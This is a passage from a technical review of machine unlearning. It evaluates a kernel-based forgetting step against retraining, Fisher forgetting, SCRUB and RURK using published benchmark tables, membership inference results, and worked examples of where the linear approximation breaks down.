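The original model fits its training data, so it makes no errors on the forget set or the retain set. Further training on the retain set, used as a baseline, did not remove the information that was meant to be forgotten, and it did badly on every readout. Fisher forgetting could match the retrained model's error on the forget set only by adding so much noise that errors on the retain and test sets also became high. The kernel method removed a similar amount of information without making those errors high.

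The kernel method also gave the best relearn times. Its rate in the membership inference attack fell within the target range. The baseline's rate showed that it had not forgotten the images, while Fisher forgetting risked the Streisand effect. The kernel step brought the output probabilities on the forget set closer to the retrained model's. The gap on the retain set was already small and hardly changed.

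Golatkar, Achille and Soatto report four more combinations of network and data set in *Forgetting Outside the Box Supplementary Material*. They tested ResNet-18 on the same two data sets, and both networks on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, after pretraining on the first 150 classes. They state that the kernel method fell within the target range in all four. They again present the results as plots.

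### Conditions that favoured the kernel step

Golatkar and colleagues made several choices that helped keep fine-tuning close to linear. They raised the weight decay coefficient to 0.1, 200 times its pretraining value, and used a penalty that pulled the weights toward w0 instead of zero. Both networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each unit's activity using a running mean and variance. Golatkar and colleagues froze these statistics during fine-tuning because the linearized network treats them as fixed. They also lengthened the computed step, because the linearized network underestimated how far the weights would move.

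An ordinary fine-tuning run would probably use standard weight decay and let the batch normalization statistics change. The experiments don't show how well the kernel step works on such a network, or on one trained from random weights. They also don't cover removing images used in pretraining.

The forget set was so small that one image changed its error by four percentage points. With only three runs, the standard deviation that sets the width of the target range is also very uncertain. If the retrained models happen to differ a lot, the range is wide and easier to hit.

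The membership attack was simple too. It relied on entropy, which doesn't depend on the correct label, so it couldn't distinguish a confident wrong answer from a confident right one. An attacker who knew the label could use that difference.

### A rerun with printed numbers

In 2023, Kurmanji and colleagues repeated the small experiments using the public code for the kernel and Fisher methods. They compared both with their own method, SCRUB, which trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. The table shows the average error on the 25 forgotten images.

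| Model | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, faces | All-CNN, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 28.8% | 28.8% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Original | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained further on retain set | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fisher | 4.8% | 15.2% | 6.4% | 39.3% |
| Kernel | 22.4% | 13.6% | 0% | 3.3% |
| SCRUB | 40.8% | 40.8% | 24.8% | 25.3% |

The kernel method always had a lower forget error than retraining, so it forgot too little. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it misclassified 5.6 of the 25 images on average, compared with 7.2 for the retrained model. The difference of 6.4 percentage points is smaller than the kernel method's standard deviation (9.2 points) and only slightly larger than the retrained model's (5.9 points). With All-CNN, the kernel method misclassified 3.4 images on average, and the retrained model again misclassified 7.2. The kernel method's average error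 of 13.6% is below the retrained model's range of about 20% to 38%, so this rerun did not reproduce the close match reported in 2020.

The face experiments are a weak test because the retrained model misclassified only about one of the 25 faces. A method that left the original model unchanged would come within five percentage points of that error rate.

The rerun does confirm that the kernel step causes little loss of accuracy. In all four settings, test error stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the original model's, while Fisher forgetting raised it by 7 to 48 points.

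Kurmanji and colleagues conclude that the kernel method "performs poorly across the board in terms of forgetting". This judgment depends partly on the goal. Their four experiments test the removal of biases, for which they want the highest possible error on the forget set. By that measure, SCRUB beats retraining as well. If the goal is to match the retrained model, SCRUB's error is too high by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 20 on the faces. The kernel method comes closer than SCRUB in every setting except All-CNN on CIFAR-10.

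### Removing the effect of swapped labels

Kurmanji and colleagues also ran a test in which matching the retrained model is clearly desirable. Following a design from Goel, Prabhu and colleagues' *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022), they swapped the labels of some training images between two classes, then used each method to forget those images. The original model learns from the swapped labels to confuse the two classes, while a model retrained without those images does not. Because the test measures errors on new images, it can detect effects of the forget set beyond memorization of particular examples.

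In the small CIFAR-10 experiment, Kurmanji and colleagues labelled 50 airplanes as cars and 50 cars as airplanes, so half the training labels in these two classes were wrong. The forget set was 20% of the data instead of 5%. They did the same with two of the celebrities. The next table gives the share of test images from the two classes that each model misclassified.

| Model | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, faces | All-CNN, faces |
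|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 24.0% | 19.0% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| Original | 56.0% | 49.0% | 57.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained further on retain set | 52.0% | 43.7% | 37.7% | 25.8% |
| Fisher | 51.5% | 56.8% | 60.0% | 57.7% |
| Kernel | 37.5% | 36.7% | 27.2% | 25.5% |
| SCRUB | 19.0% | 26.0% | 11.3% | 4.3% |

The kernel method removed about 40% to 60% of the extra errors that the swapped labels had caused, far more than Fisher forgetting did. With All-CNN on the faces, continuing to train on the retain set worked about as well as the kernel method. SCRUB came much closer to the retrained model in all four settings.

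Goel and colleagues point out that unlearning sometimes requires learning as well as forgetting. Here, a model trained without the swapped labels should classify new images better than the original does. The kernel step can make this improvement because its formula uses the retained labels. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the test error over all five classes from 41.0% to 32.6%, compared with 26.7% for retraining.

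The comparison may favour SCRUB somewhat, because Kurmanji and colleagues chose its batch sizes and number of training steps separately for each small data set and network, and describe no similar tuning for the kernel method. They suggest that methods like the kernel step do poorly because the retrained weights are farther from the original ones than the theory assumes. This explanation fits the larger errors in the swapped-label test, but they present it only as a hypothesis.

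### A comparison with ten other methods

The kernel method does better in the most recent comparison, *The Unseen Threat*, which uses ResNet-18 and 1,000 training images from the same five CIFAR-10 classes. The forget set is 100 airplane images, half of that class and 10% of the data. The study compares eleven existing methods, including the kernel method, and introduces another, RURK, which trains on the retain set while raising the loss on the forgotten images and on noisy copies of them.

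The overall score is the average gap from the retrained model on four measures: the errors on the retain, forget and test sets, and the success rate of a membership inference attack. The attack uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, which gives it more information than the entropy-based attack has. In the table, the attack column gives the share of forgotten images that the attack classified as training data.

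| Model | Forget error | Test error | Attack | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 8.3% | 5.2% | 73.0% | 0 |
| Original | 0% | 4.6% | 95.3% | 7.8 |
| Fisher | 12.7% | 11.2% | 52.7% | 9.5 |
| Kernel | 7.0% | 4.6% | 84.0% | 3.2 |
| SCRUB | 1.3% | 5.3% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| RURK | 5.7% | 6.2% | 66.7% | 2.6 |

The kernel method had the smallest average gap of the eleven existing methods. Only RURK did better, by 0.6 points, which is a small lead for three runs. The kernel step brought the forget error within 1.3 points of the retrained model's and left the average errors on the retain and test sets unchanged. Relearning took 4.7 epochs, compared with 3.3 after retraining, so this test showed no sign of leftover information.

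Nearly all of the kernel method's gap from retraining comes from the membership inference attack (MIA). On the original model, the attack classified 95 of the 100 forgotten images as training data. The kernel step reduced this to 84, about halfway to the retrained model's 73. The paper's discussion calls this result the "highest MIA accuracy", but the paper defines MIA accuracy as the attack's failure rate, which is low for the kernel method. The paper still correctly concludes that the kernel method remains vulnerable.

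Two details of the setup make the retrained model a less reliable reference. The main text says that the networks were trained from scratch, but according to the appendix, the small experiments started from a network pretrained on the full CIFAR-10 data set. That pretraining almost certainly included the forgotten airplanes, which also come from CIFAR-10. This probably helps explain why the retrained network misclassified so few of them, and it leaves less for any unlearning method to remove. The original model was also fine-tuned for 25 epochs and the retrained one for 100, so some of their difference may be unrelated to the forgotten images.

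The kernel method failed when the forget set was the whole airplane class. The network misclassified every forgotten image, as it should, but its accuracy on the four remaining classes fell to exactly 25% in all three runs, the score it would get by giving every image the same label. The retrained model was 93.3% accurate on test images from those classes. Retraining only the last few layers, a method called EU-k, worked best in this case, with an average gap of 2.3 compared with 35.8 for the kernel method.

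Across these studies, the kernel step tends to do worse when the forget set is larger. It came fairly close to retraining when the forget set was 5% or 10% of the data. At 20%, it removed about half the effect of the swapped labels, but it failed when the 20% was a whole class. In the FashionMNIST test by Bui and colleagues, it caused almost no forgetting at 80%. But the studies differ in many other ways, so they don't establish that size is the cause.

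### Recognizing slightly altered images

An unlearned model and a retrained model may give the same answers on the forgotten images but different answers on very similar images. *The Unseen Threat* tests for this by making 100 copies of each forgotten image, with slight random noise added to the pixels of each. It then divides the share of copies that the unlearned model classifies correctly by the retrained model's share. A ratio above 1 is called residual knowledge, because the unlearned model recognizes the altered copies more often than a model trained without the original image.

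For example, if the unlearned model recognizes 90 of the 100 copies and the retrained model recognizes 75, the ratio is 1.2. One possible consequence, according to the paper, is that an attacker might still get a face-recognition payment system to accept an altered photograph of a customer who has asked to be removed.

The next table gives results for the 100 forgotten airplane images at several noise levels. Each level is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The middle columns show how often each model recognized the images.

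| Noise | Original | Kernel | Retrained | Forgotten images with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93.0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| 0.013 | 99.5% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 11% |
| 0.019 | 95.6% | 86.7% | 81.5% | 26% |
| 0.031 | 86.4% | 78.8% | 68.8% | 48% |

The kernel model recognized the forgotten images more often than the retrained model at every noise level. At the highest level, it was a little less than halfway from the original model to the retrained one. The paper attributes the difference to the higher-order terms that the linear approximation ignores, but doesn't test this explanation separately.

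The two models disagreed on some of the unaltered images, even though the first row shows zero. The kernel model misclassified 7 of these images and the retrained model 13, so there were at least 6 that only the kernel model recognized. The row shows zero because, without noise, all 100 copies of an image are identical, and each model gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. The ratio can then be 0, 1 or undefined, but never a finite number above 1.

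The other values in that column are also hard to interpret. An image counts even if the kernel model recognizes 91 copies and the retrained model 90. If two retrained models recognized different numbers of copies of every image, each would be ahead on about half of the images by chance, so the 48% at the highest noise level is not strong evidence of leftover information by itself. The paper does not report the same count for a second retrained model, which would be a useful control. The difference in average recognition rates, 78.8% against 68.8%, is better evidence, although it also depends on a single retrained model.

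The kernel method does better on another of the paper's measures, which is how often a model's label differs from the retrained model's. At the highest noise level, the labels differed on 12.9% of the altered images for the kernel method and 17.7% for RURK. RURK matched the retrained model more often than the kernel method did when the noise was slight, but it suppresses recognition so strongly that, at higher noise levels, it recognizes fewer of the images than the retrained model does.

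### Is the retrained model the right standard?

All these tests score a method by how closely it matches retraining. Some researchers object that a match is not enough to show that a model has forgotten, and that a model can forget without matching.

Kurmanji and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Thudi and colleagues that training on two data sets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights. No one can therefore prove from the weights alone which data produced them. Even the one-weight model fitted by least squares can end up with the same weight from two such data sets. Retraining on (1, 1) and (2, 4) gives a weight of 9/5 = 1.8, and training on the forgotten example, (1, 6), together with (2, 1.5) also gives 9/5.

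This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to check from the weights alone whether a company used someone's data. It is less serious for privacy, because someone who sees the weight 1.8 learns no more about (1, 6) than they would have from honest retraining, which gives the same weight. Formal definitions of unlearning also avoid the problem because they apply to the whole procedure, for every data set and forget set, instead of to a single set of weights.

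Goel and colleagues prove that two networks can have almost the same weights and test error but differ greatly in fairness and in how well they resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. A classifier that uses only the sign of w·x illustrates how this is possible. Weights of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close, but they give opposite answers on every input except zero. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are in trained networks. It is still a reason not to rely on the small distance between weights that the kernel step aims for.

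Goel and colleagues also argue that an unlearning method need not match one particular retrained model. A network with random weights contains no information about the forget set, but it is very far from any trained model. More commonly, retraining with a different learning rate or weight decay can give a different model that is equally free of the forgotten data. They therefore count an unlearning method as valid if its results are indistinguishable from those of at least one training procedure that uses only the retain set.

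That definition needs another condition. Otherwise, the "training procedure" could ignore its data and always output the original model's weights, and the original model would count as unlearned. One way to rule this out is to require that the procedure be chosen without knowledge of the forget set.

They argue that a model can differ from the retrained one in forget error or output probabilities and still have forgotten the data. They consider membership inference a more telling test, because a model that has forgotten the data should pass it. By that standard, the kernel method's result against the attack in *The Unseen Threat* is more worrying than its small gap in forget error. However, the attack also classified 73% of the forgotten images as training data when applied to the retrained model, which was not trained on them, so a high rate alone does not prove that information remains.

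The kernel method tries to predict the specific model that training from w0 on the retain set with the same settings would produce. The distance between the prediction and that model shows how well the linear approximation worked, whether or not an attacker could exploit the remaining difference.

Two models retrained with different random seeds disagree on some images, so a single disagreement between an unlearned model and a retrained one is not evidence of incomplete forgetting. Comparing behaviour across many models can show whether a difference is meaningful. *The Unseen Threat* incorrectly states that exact unlearning would rule out disagreement. Exact unlearning gives the same distribution of models as retraining, but two models drawn from that distribution can still differ. Yong and colleagues recommend checking whether the remaining difference from retraining looks random or structured,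 in the hidden layers as well as in the outputs.

Kurmanji and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on CIFAR-10. They trained 256 models on random halves of the training set and applied each unlearning method to every model with 10,000 different forget sets. For each image of one class, they compared the confidence of 256 models that had forgotten it with that of 256 models that had never seen it. If the two distributions are the same, an attacker who sees only this confidence can do no better than guess. This test doesn't require an unlearned model to match any particular retrained one.

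The evaluation by Kurmanji and colleagues took more than 2.5 million unlearning runs per method and did not include the kernel method. A smaller version would be feasible with the 500-image data sets, where fine-tuning a few hundred reference models takes little computing time. It would show whether the kernel method's lower forget errors and higher recognition rates fall outside the normal variation between retrained models.

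## Where the approximation is weak

The forgetting step leads exactly to the retrained weights of a linearized network. For the same to be true of a real network, five conditions must hold:

1. The outputs are linear in the weights over the distance that training covers.
2. The loss is squared error.
3. Training continues until it converges.
4. The original and retrained models have the same starting weights, settings and randomness.
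5. The kernel is invertible.

Fine-tuned image classifiers break most of these conditions to some degree. In the supplement to the kernel paper, Golatkar and colleagues describe four adjustments that improved their results anyway, though each has a drawback.

### Linearity over short and long distances

For example, the network f(x) = θ²x has a single weight, which starts at θ = 1, and trains on one example with x = 1. Its derivative with respect to θ is 2 at the start, so the linearized output is 1 + 2(θ − 1). The table compares the weight that fits the label with the weight the linearized network predicts.

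| Label | True θ | Linearized θ | Real output at the linearized θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | 1.1 | 1.105 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

If the weight has to move by δ, the linear solution overshoots by δ²/2, so moving ten times as far makes the error a hundred times as large.

The kernel of this network is (2θ)², which is 4 at the start, 4.84 at θ = 1.1 and 16 at θ = 2. It would stay constant if the network were linear in its weights, so researchers track the kernel to see how far larger networks depart from linearity. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tracks it in three convolutional networks trained on standard image datasets. The kernel changed a lot in roughly the first 2,000 iterations. After that it kept changing, but more slowly and within a narrow region.

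To test whether the later changes matter, researchers stopped ordinary training at different points and trained the linearized network for the rest of a 10,000-iteration run. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, especially after iteration 2,000. In another setting, the kernel kept changing throughout training, with no separate phases. *How Learnable Grids Recover Fine Detail in Low Dimensions* (2025) reports that the kernel of networks 512 units wide changed greatly from start to finish but was fairly constant in the second half of training.

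Zhou and colleagues measured the change as 1 minus the cosine similarity between two kernel matrices, which ignores their overall size. This measure would show no change in the one-weight network's kernel when it grew from 4 to 16. That growth matters for unlearning because a kernel four times as large means gradients twice as long, so the same change in output needs only half the change in weight.

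These networks did not start from pretrained weights. Pretraining may take a network past the phase of fast change, but a new task with a new output layer could start another.

### Holding the weights near w0

The first adjustment is weight decay toward the pretrained weights, which shortens the distance over which the network has to be linear. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues give a formula for the strength needed. For squared loss, the weights stay within a distance r of w0 if

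λ ≥ 2L‖Y − f0‖ / r,

where L is the fastest rate at which the outputs can change with the weights. A network that starts with large errors therefore needs strong decay, but it also has the most to learn. In the one-weight example, keeping θ within 0.1 of its start limits the output to 1.21, so the network can't learn a label of 4.

This adjustment also restricts the method to models whose operators planned for deletion, because the penalty must be applied when the original model is trained. In their mixed-privacy paper, Golatkar and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained linearized networks directly. Stronger decay left less information about the forgotten images, but too much raised test error. They used decay 50 to 100 times stronger in their forgetting experiments than in their accuracy comparison.

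### Where to linearize, and how much to forget

Golatkar and colleagues' choice to take the Jacobian at the trained weights instead of w0 concedes that the gradients changed appreciably during fine-tuning.

For example, suppose the one-weight network trains on ten examples, all with x = 1. The retained examples have the label 1.21 and the forgotten ones have the label 4. Least squares makes the output equal to the average label, so the retrained model outputs 1.21.

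| Examples forgotten | Output before forgetting | Output after the step, linearized at w0 | Output after the step, linearized at the trained weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| 5 of 10 | 2.61 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| 9 of 10 | 3.72 | 0.45 | 1.63 |

The step linearized at w0 goes too far because the slope there is too shallow for the region the step crosses. The step linearized at the trained weight stops short because the slope there is too steep. The second step has the smaller error in every row, but both errors grow quickly with the number of forgotten examples.

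Theory for convex models also suggests that errors grow with the size of the forget set. In the mixed-privacy paper, Golatkar and colleagues prove that removing b of n examples moves the minimum of the loss by at most 2bG/(nμ), where μ is the weight decay coefficient and G is an upper bound on the length of the loss gradient. Doubling the forget set doubles this limit. Because a linear approximation's error grows with the square of the distance, that error could become four times as large. This is one possible reason the kernel step tended to do worse on larger forget sets in experiments.

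### Cross-entropy in place of squared loss

For squared loss, the gradient with respect to the outputs is linear, and its slope is always 1. For cross-entropy, the slope depends on the network's confidence. Suppose a classifier has one output, which it converts into a probability p for the correct class. The gradient is p − 1 and the curvature is p(1 − p). A linear approximation of the gradient reaches zero after the output has risen by

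(1 − p) / (p(1 − p)) = 1/p.

If the output starts at 0, p is 0.5 and the predicted rise is 2. If it starts at −5, where the network is confident in the wrong class, p is 0.0067 and the predicted rise is 149. Golatkar and colleagues suspected this problem when they replaced the Hessian of the loss with the identity matrix.

With a curvature of 1, the predicted rise is only 1 − p, or 0.5 and 0.99 in the two cases. The second prediction is no longer enormous, but it leaves the output at about −4, where the network still gives the correct class a probability below 2%. Real training would continue until the network classified the example correctly. The adjusted approximation therefore no longer models the loss that the network trains on. The step may still have a useful direction, but its length is unreliable.

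Cross-entropy also has no natural end point, because the loss on a correctly classified example keeps falling as the output grows. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) shows that, as a result, at least one entry of the kernel of a fully connected or residual network differs from its infinite-width value by at least λ_min/(2n²) at some point in training. Here n is the number of training examples and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel on them. This holds for every finite width, so a wider network does not avoid it.

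The guaranteed difference is tiny when n is large, but the changes in the experiments were easy to see. The outputs and kernel of a network 2,000 units wide both diverged over 10,000 epochs of training on six points. The kernel of another network, trained for 100,000 epochs to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, also diverged.

Yu and colleagues note that wide networks stay close to the infinite-width kernel early in training. Golatkar and colleagues stopped soon after the training error reached zero, which should have limited the drift from that kernel. Their weight decay should have helped too, because it gives the loss a minimum at finite weights.

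### The trapezium trick

In the kernel paper, Golatkar and colleagues report that the closed-form solution was "misaligned with weights actually learned by SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm). The linearized network moved in the right direction but usually ended too close to w0. They suggest this may be because continuous training is difficult to match to discrete steps. The identity matrix may also contribute, because it sets the curvature of cross-entropy to 1 in every direction when the true value is never above 1/2, which makes the predicted movement too short.

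They correct the length with what they call the "isosceles trapezium trick". Write w_lin for the end points of the linearized network and w for those of the real one. The shorter parallel side of the trapezium joins w_lin(all) to w_lin(retain). The longer one joins the real original weights, w(all), to the unknown retrained weights. The two remaining sides are equally long, which gives

‖w(retain) − w(all)‖ = ‖w_lin(retain) − w_lin(all)‖ + 2 sin α ‖w_lin(all) − w(all)‖,

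where α is the angle between a slanted side and the perpendicular to the parallel sides. Everything on the right can be computed without retraining. The trick keeps the direction of the linearized step and changes only its length.

The trick is exact if the real network moves outward symmetrically in the two runs, but simple undershooting doesn't produce that symmetry. In the two-weight example from the derivation, linearized training starts at (0, 0) and ends at (1, 2) on all the data and at (1, 0) on the retain set. Suppose real training goes 20% further in both runs, to (1.2, 2.4) and (1.2, 0). The correct step lowers the second weight by 2.4. The uncorrected step lowers it by 2 and the trapezium step by 2.8, so the trick replaces an undershoot of 0.4 with an overshoot of 0.4.

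The published results suggest that the trick did better than this in practice. The outputs on the forget set did not start to move away from the retrained model's before the end of the lengthened step, as they would have if the step had been much too long. However, the step needed a correction, so the closed form alone did not predict the retrained weights. Lengthening is not always the right correction, because the linear solution for the one-weight network θ²x already goes too far.

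### Training that stops early

The closed form assumes infinite training time. If gradient flow in the same two-weight example stops at time 5 (500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01), the original model is at (1.09, 1.85) instead of (1, 2), and the retrained model is at (0.99, 0). The closed-form step still subtracts 2 from the second weight, so it ends at (1.09, −0.15). The error is small because training was nearly complete.

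The formula for the weights at a finite time could replace the closed form, but the operator would need to know which time corresponds to a real training run with momentum, random batches and a changing learning rate. Golatkar and colleagues mention this matching problem.

### Different starting points and different orders

The order of the batches affects where training ends in a real network, but not in a linearized network without weight decay, where any run that fits the labels exactly reaches the solution nearest w0. Using the same random seed for the retrained model does not fully solve this problem, because removing examples changes the contents of the batches.

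The closed form also assumes that the retain and forget sets were mixed in training, but modern models often learn from one data set after another. Suppose the two-weight model learns its two examples one at a time, fitting each exactly, and the operator then applies the usual step of (0, −2). The correct weights are (1, 0), which give an output of 1 on both examples.

| Order of training | Weights before | Weights after | Retain output | Forget output |
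|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Forget example first | (1, 1.5) | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Retain example first | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 2 | 1 |

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for methods that use only gradients on the forget set. If two linear models learn from the same data in different orders and gradient ascent is then applied to both, their predictions move apart exponentially, so at most one model can stay close to the retrained model's predictions.

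They also fine-tuned language models with 1 to 14 billion weights on four data sets in different orders, then tried to remove one of them. Forgetting was usually slowest when that data set had come last. The theorem does not apply to the kernel step, which uses the retain set, but that step also depends on the training history because its formula contains w0. If the forget set was part of an earlier stage, the starting weights of the last stage already contain its influence.

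### Nearly identical examples in both sets

Yu, Tian and Chen prove that the infinite-width kernels of fully connected and residual networks are invertible whenever the inputs are distinct. But an invertible kernel can still cause problems, because its smallest eigenvalue can be very close to zero if two inputs are almost the same.

The derivation included such a case. A retain example with gradient (1, 0) and label 1 and a forget example with gradient (1, 0.1) and label 3 led to a step of (0, −20). The two gradients differ only slightly, and only in the second weight, so that weight must be large to fit both labels. The kernel's eigenvalues are 2.005 and 0.005, so inverting it multiplies errors along the second eigenvector by 200. Adding a ridge λ limits this amplification.

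| λ | Original output on the retain and forget examples | Forgetting step | Retrained output on the retain example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 3.00 | (0, −20) | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.17 and 2.83 | (−0.17, −16.68) | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.66 and 2.33 | (−0.67, −6.72) | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.86 and 1.96 | (−0.95, −1.04) | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.33 and 1.34 | (−0.83, −0.17) | 0.50 |

The shorter step worsens the fit even to labels that do not conflict. With λ = 1, the retrained model, which has a single label to learn, gets only halfway to it.

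Near-duplicates are a problem even when their labels agree. The exact step is then close to zero, but without a ridge, an error of 0.1 in the formula's bracketed term changes the step by 1. Such errors are hard to avoid on a nonlinear network.

A real training run may also stop long before it fits the conflict. With gradient flow until time 20, the weights in this example reach only (1.90, 1.99). Subtracting 20 from the second weight leaves it at −18, while the retrained model's value is 0. With λ = 0.1, the step ends at (0.96, 0.95), which gives outputs of 0.96 and 1.05, close to the retrained model's output of 1 on both examples. A ridge in the formula can partly make up for early stopping, but the operator has to choose its size without seeing the retrained model.

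### Repeated requests

If the operator always takes the Jacobians at w0, dividing a large deletion into smaller ones doesn't reduce the error, because the result is the same. Each step ends at the linearized solution without the examples deleted so far, and the next step begins there, so the intermediate solutions cancel.

Recomputing the Jacobian at the current weights before each request reduces the error. When the one-weight network forgets five of its ten examples in a single step from the trained weight, its output ends at 1.40. When it forgets them one at a time, with a new linearization before each step, the output ends at 1.24, much closer to the correct 1.21. But this requires a pass through the retain set for every request.

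Noise also accumulates. If each request adds independent noise of the same size, the standard deviation after ten requests is about 3.2 times as large as after one. The operator could avoid this by keeping a noise-free copy of the weights, but that copy might still contain the traces the noise was meant to hide.

Gradient ascent methods have a different problem. In their work on plasticity collapse, Shi and colleagues derive the update for a linearized network trained by ascending the loss on each forget set and descending it on the retain set. In directions that only the forget gradients cover, each update multiplies the existing error by a factor above 1. The kernel step avoids this growth because it has a fixed end point.

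### Training from random weights

Golatkar and colleagues designed the kernel step for fine-tuning, and linearity is harder to justify when training starts from random weights. According to *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025), realistic models usually move too far for the closed form to hold. The retrained model may also start from a new random draw, which would make the formula's single w0 the wrong starting point.

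In their forecasting study, Shi and colleagues test the kernel approximation in this setting with transformer networks. They average kernel predictions over several random starting points to estimate what a retrained model would forecast, then fine-tune the original model toward these estimates. They add a learned correction because they found a "substantial and non-negligible" difference between the kernel's predictions and those of trained networks. The table shows the normalized error between each model's forecasts and the retrained model's on the forgotten data.

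| Data | Original model | Kernel estimates | Kernel estimates with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 6.6% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| Road traffic | 15.6% | 11.4% | 9.9% |
| Brain signals (EEG) | 5.2% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Human activity | 12.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The kernel estimates alone closed about a fifth to a quarter of the gap, so the approximation contained some useful information. The correction closed more of the gap for three of the data sets. Some of the remaining gap may be ordinary variation between random starts. These results come from fine-tuning toward kernel predictions, so they don't show how well a single kernel step would work.

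Golatkar and colleagues write in the mixed-privacy paper that their earlier approximation works well on small image data sets but becomes less accurate on larger ones, and that it does not remove all the information. They went on to train a linearized network directly, so that the network is linear by design.

### Earlier evidence from influence functions

Influence functions, which estimate how leaving out one training example would change a model, had already shown similar problems. They multiply the example's gradient by the inverse Hessian at the trained weights, which is a Newton step for a single example. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested these estimates on data sets ranging from small tables to ImageNet, a very large photograph collection. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks, often wrong for deep ones such as ResNet-50, and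 very imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depended on weight decay, network width and the choice of test examples.

Bae and colleagues (2022) later questioned whether retraining was the right comparison. In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, they found that influence functions often better match a procedure that removes the example and continues training from the trained weights, with penalties that keep the weights and outputs close to their old values. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, still considered the cause of the fragility unclear, and examined the procedures earlier studies had used to check the estimates. Such checks are difficult because leaving out one example can change a network less than a new random seed does.

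Zhang and Zhang (2022) connected influence functions to the neural tangent kernel in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-Parameterized Regime*. For two-layer networks trained with squared loss and a penalty on the weights, they proved that widening the network can make the error of a kernel-based estimate arbitrarily small. They also found that the usual Hessian-based estimate is inaccurate when the penalty is weak. This agrees with the small examples above, where a weak ridge leaves the result sensitive to small errors.

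## Training a linearized network so that the step is exact

In their mixed-privacy paper, Golatkar and colleagues train the linearized network itself and use it to make predictions. This avoids the errors of linearizing after training, because the outputs are linear in the weights that forgetting changes, no matter how far training moves those weights.

### Core weights and user weights

The method divides the data into core data, which nobody will ask to withdraw, and user data, which people may withdraw at any time. A public collection of photographs could serve as core data. Ordinary training on it, with cross-entropy loss, produces the core weights, w0. The user weights, d, then enter the model linearly:

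f(x) = f0(x) + J(x)d.

Here f0 and J are the outputs and the Jacobian of the network at the core weights, so d is the displacement w − w0 from earlier. Training starts from d = 0 and minimizes

(1/2N) Σ ‖f0(x) + J(x)d − y‖² + (μ/2)‖d‖²

over the N user examples, where y is the label and μ the strength of weight decay. This loss is quadratic in d and has a single minimum.

Training on the user data never changes the core weights. Setting d to zero therefore removes all the user data at once and leaves the model that came out of training on the core data. To remove only some of the user data, the operator takes a Newton step on the retained loss,

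d − H_r⁻¹ g_r,

which is exact for a quadratic loss. The kernel formula leads to the same point, but for 15,000 images in 256 classes, its matrix would have nearly four million rows. The Hessian is also too large to store, so the method computes the step without forming either matrix.

### Finding the step without a stored Jacobian

The linearized model requires only the product of J(x) and d, called a Jacobian-vector product, which a single pass through the network can compute without forming J(x) itself. Alongside each layer's normal output, the program calculates how fast that output changes as the weights move along d. For the network u·v·x + b with u = 1, v = 2, b = 0, input x = 1 and d = (0.1, 0.1, 0), the product u·x is 1 and changes by 0.1. Multiplying by v gives 2, with a change of 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, so the linearized output is 2.3, as before. Calculating these changes roughly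 doubles the computation of an ordinary pass. The increase is smaller if the operator linearizes only the final layers, as Golatkar and colleagues did.

The same products give the forgetting step. Consider the auxiliary function

q(v) = ½ vᵀ H_r v − g_rᵀ v.

Its gradient, H_r v − g_r, is zero only at v = H_r⁻¹ g_r, so minimizing q gives the vector to subtract from d. The first term needs no stored Hessian, because

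vᵀ H_r v = (1/N_r) Σ ‖J(x)v‖² + μ‖v‖²,

where the sum runs over the N_r retained examples. (The paper's main text omits the factor 1/N_r, which the loss requires and the appendix includes.) The program computes g_r once over the whole retain set, then minimizes q by SGD, estimating the sum from random batches.

In the two-weight example with a ridge of 1, the original weights are (1, 1) and the retrained ones (0.5, 0). Here g_r is (1, 1) and H_r has 2 and 1 on its diagonal. Gradient descent on q with a learning rate of 0.5 gives:

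| Steps | v | Weights after subtracting v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.75) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.875) | (0.5, 0.125) |

The first weight is correct after one step, but the error in the second only halves with each step. The retained example doesn't depend on the second weight, so only weight decay moves that weight back to zero. With a ridge of 0.01, halving the error would take about 138 steps. The changes that training on the forget set made in the null space of the retain set are therefore the slowest to disappear, which is one reason stronger weight decay helps.

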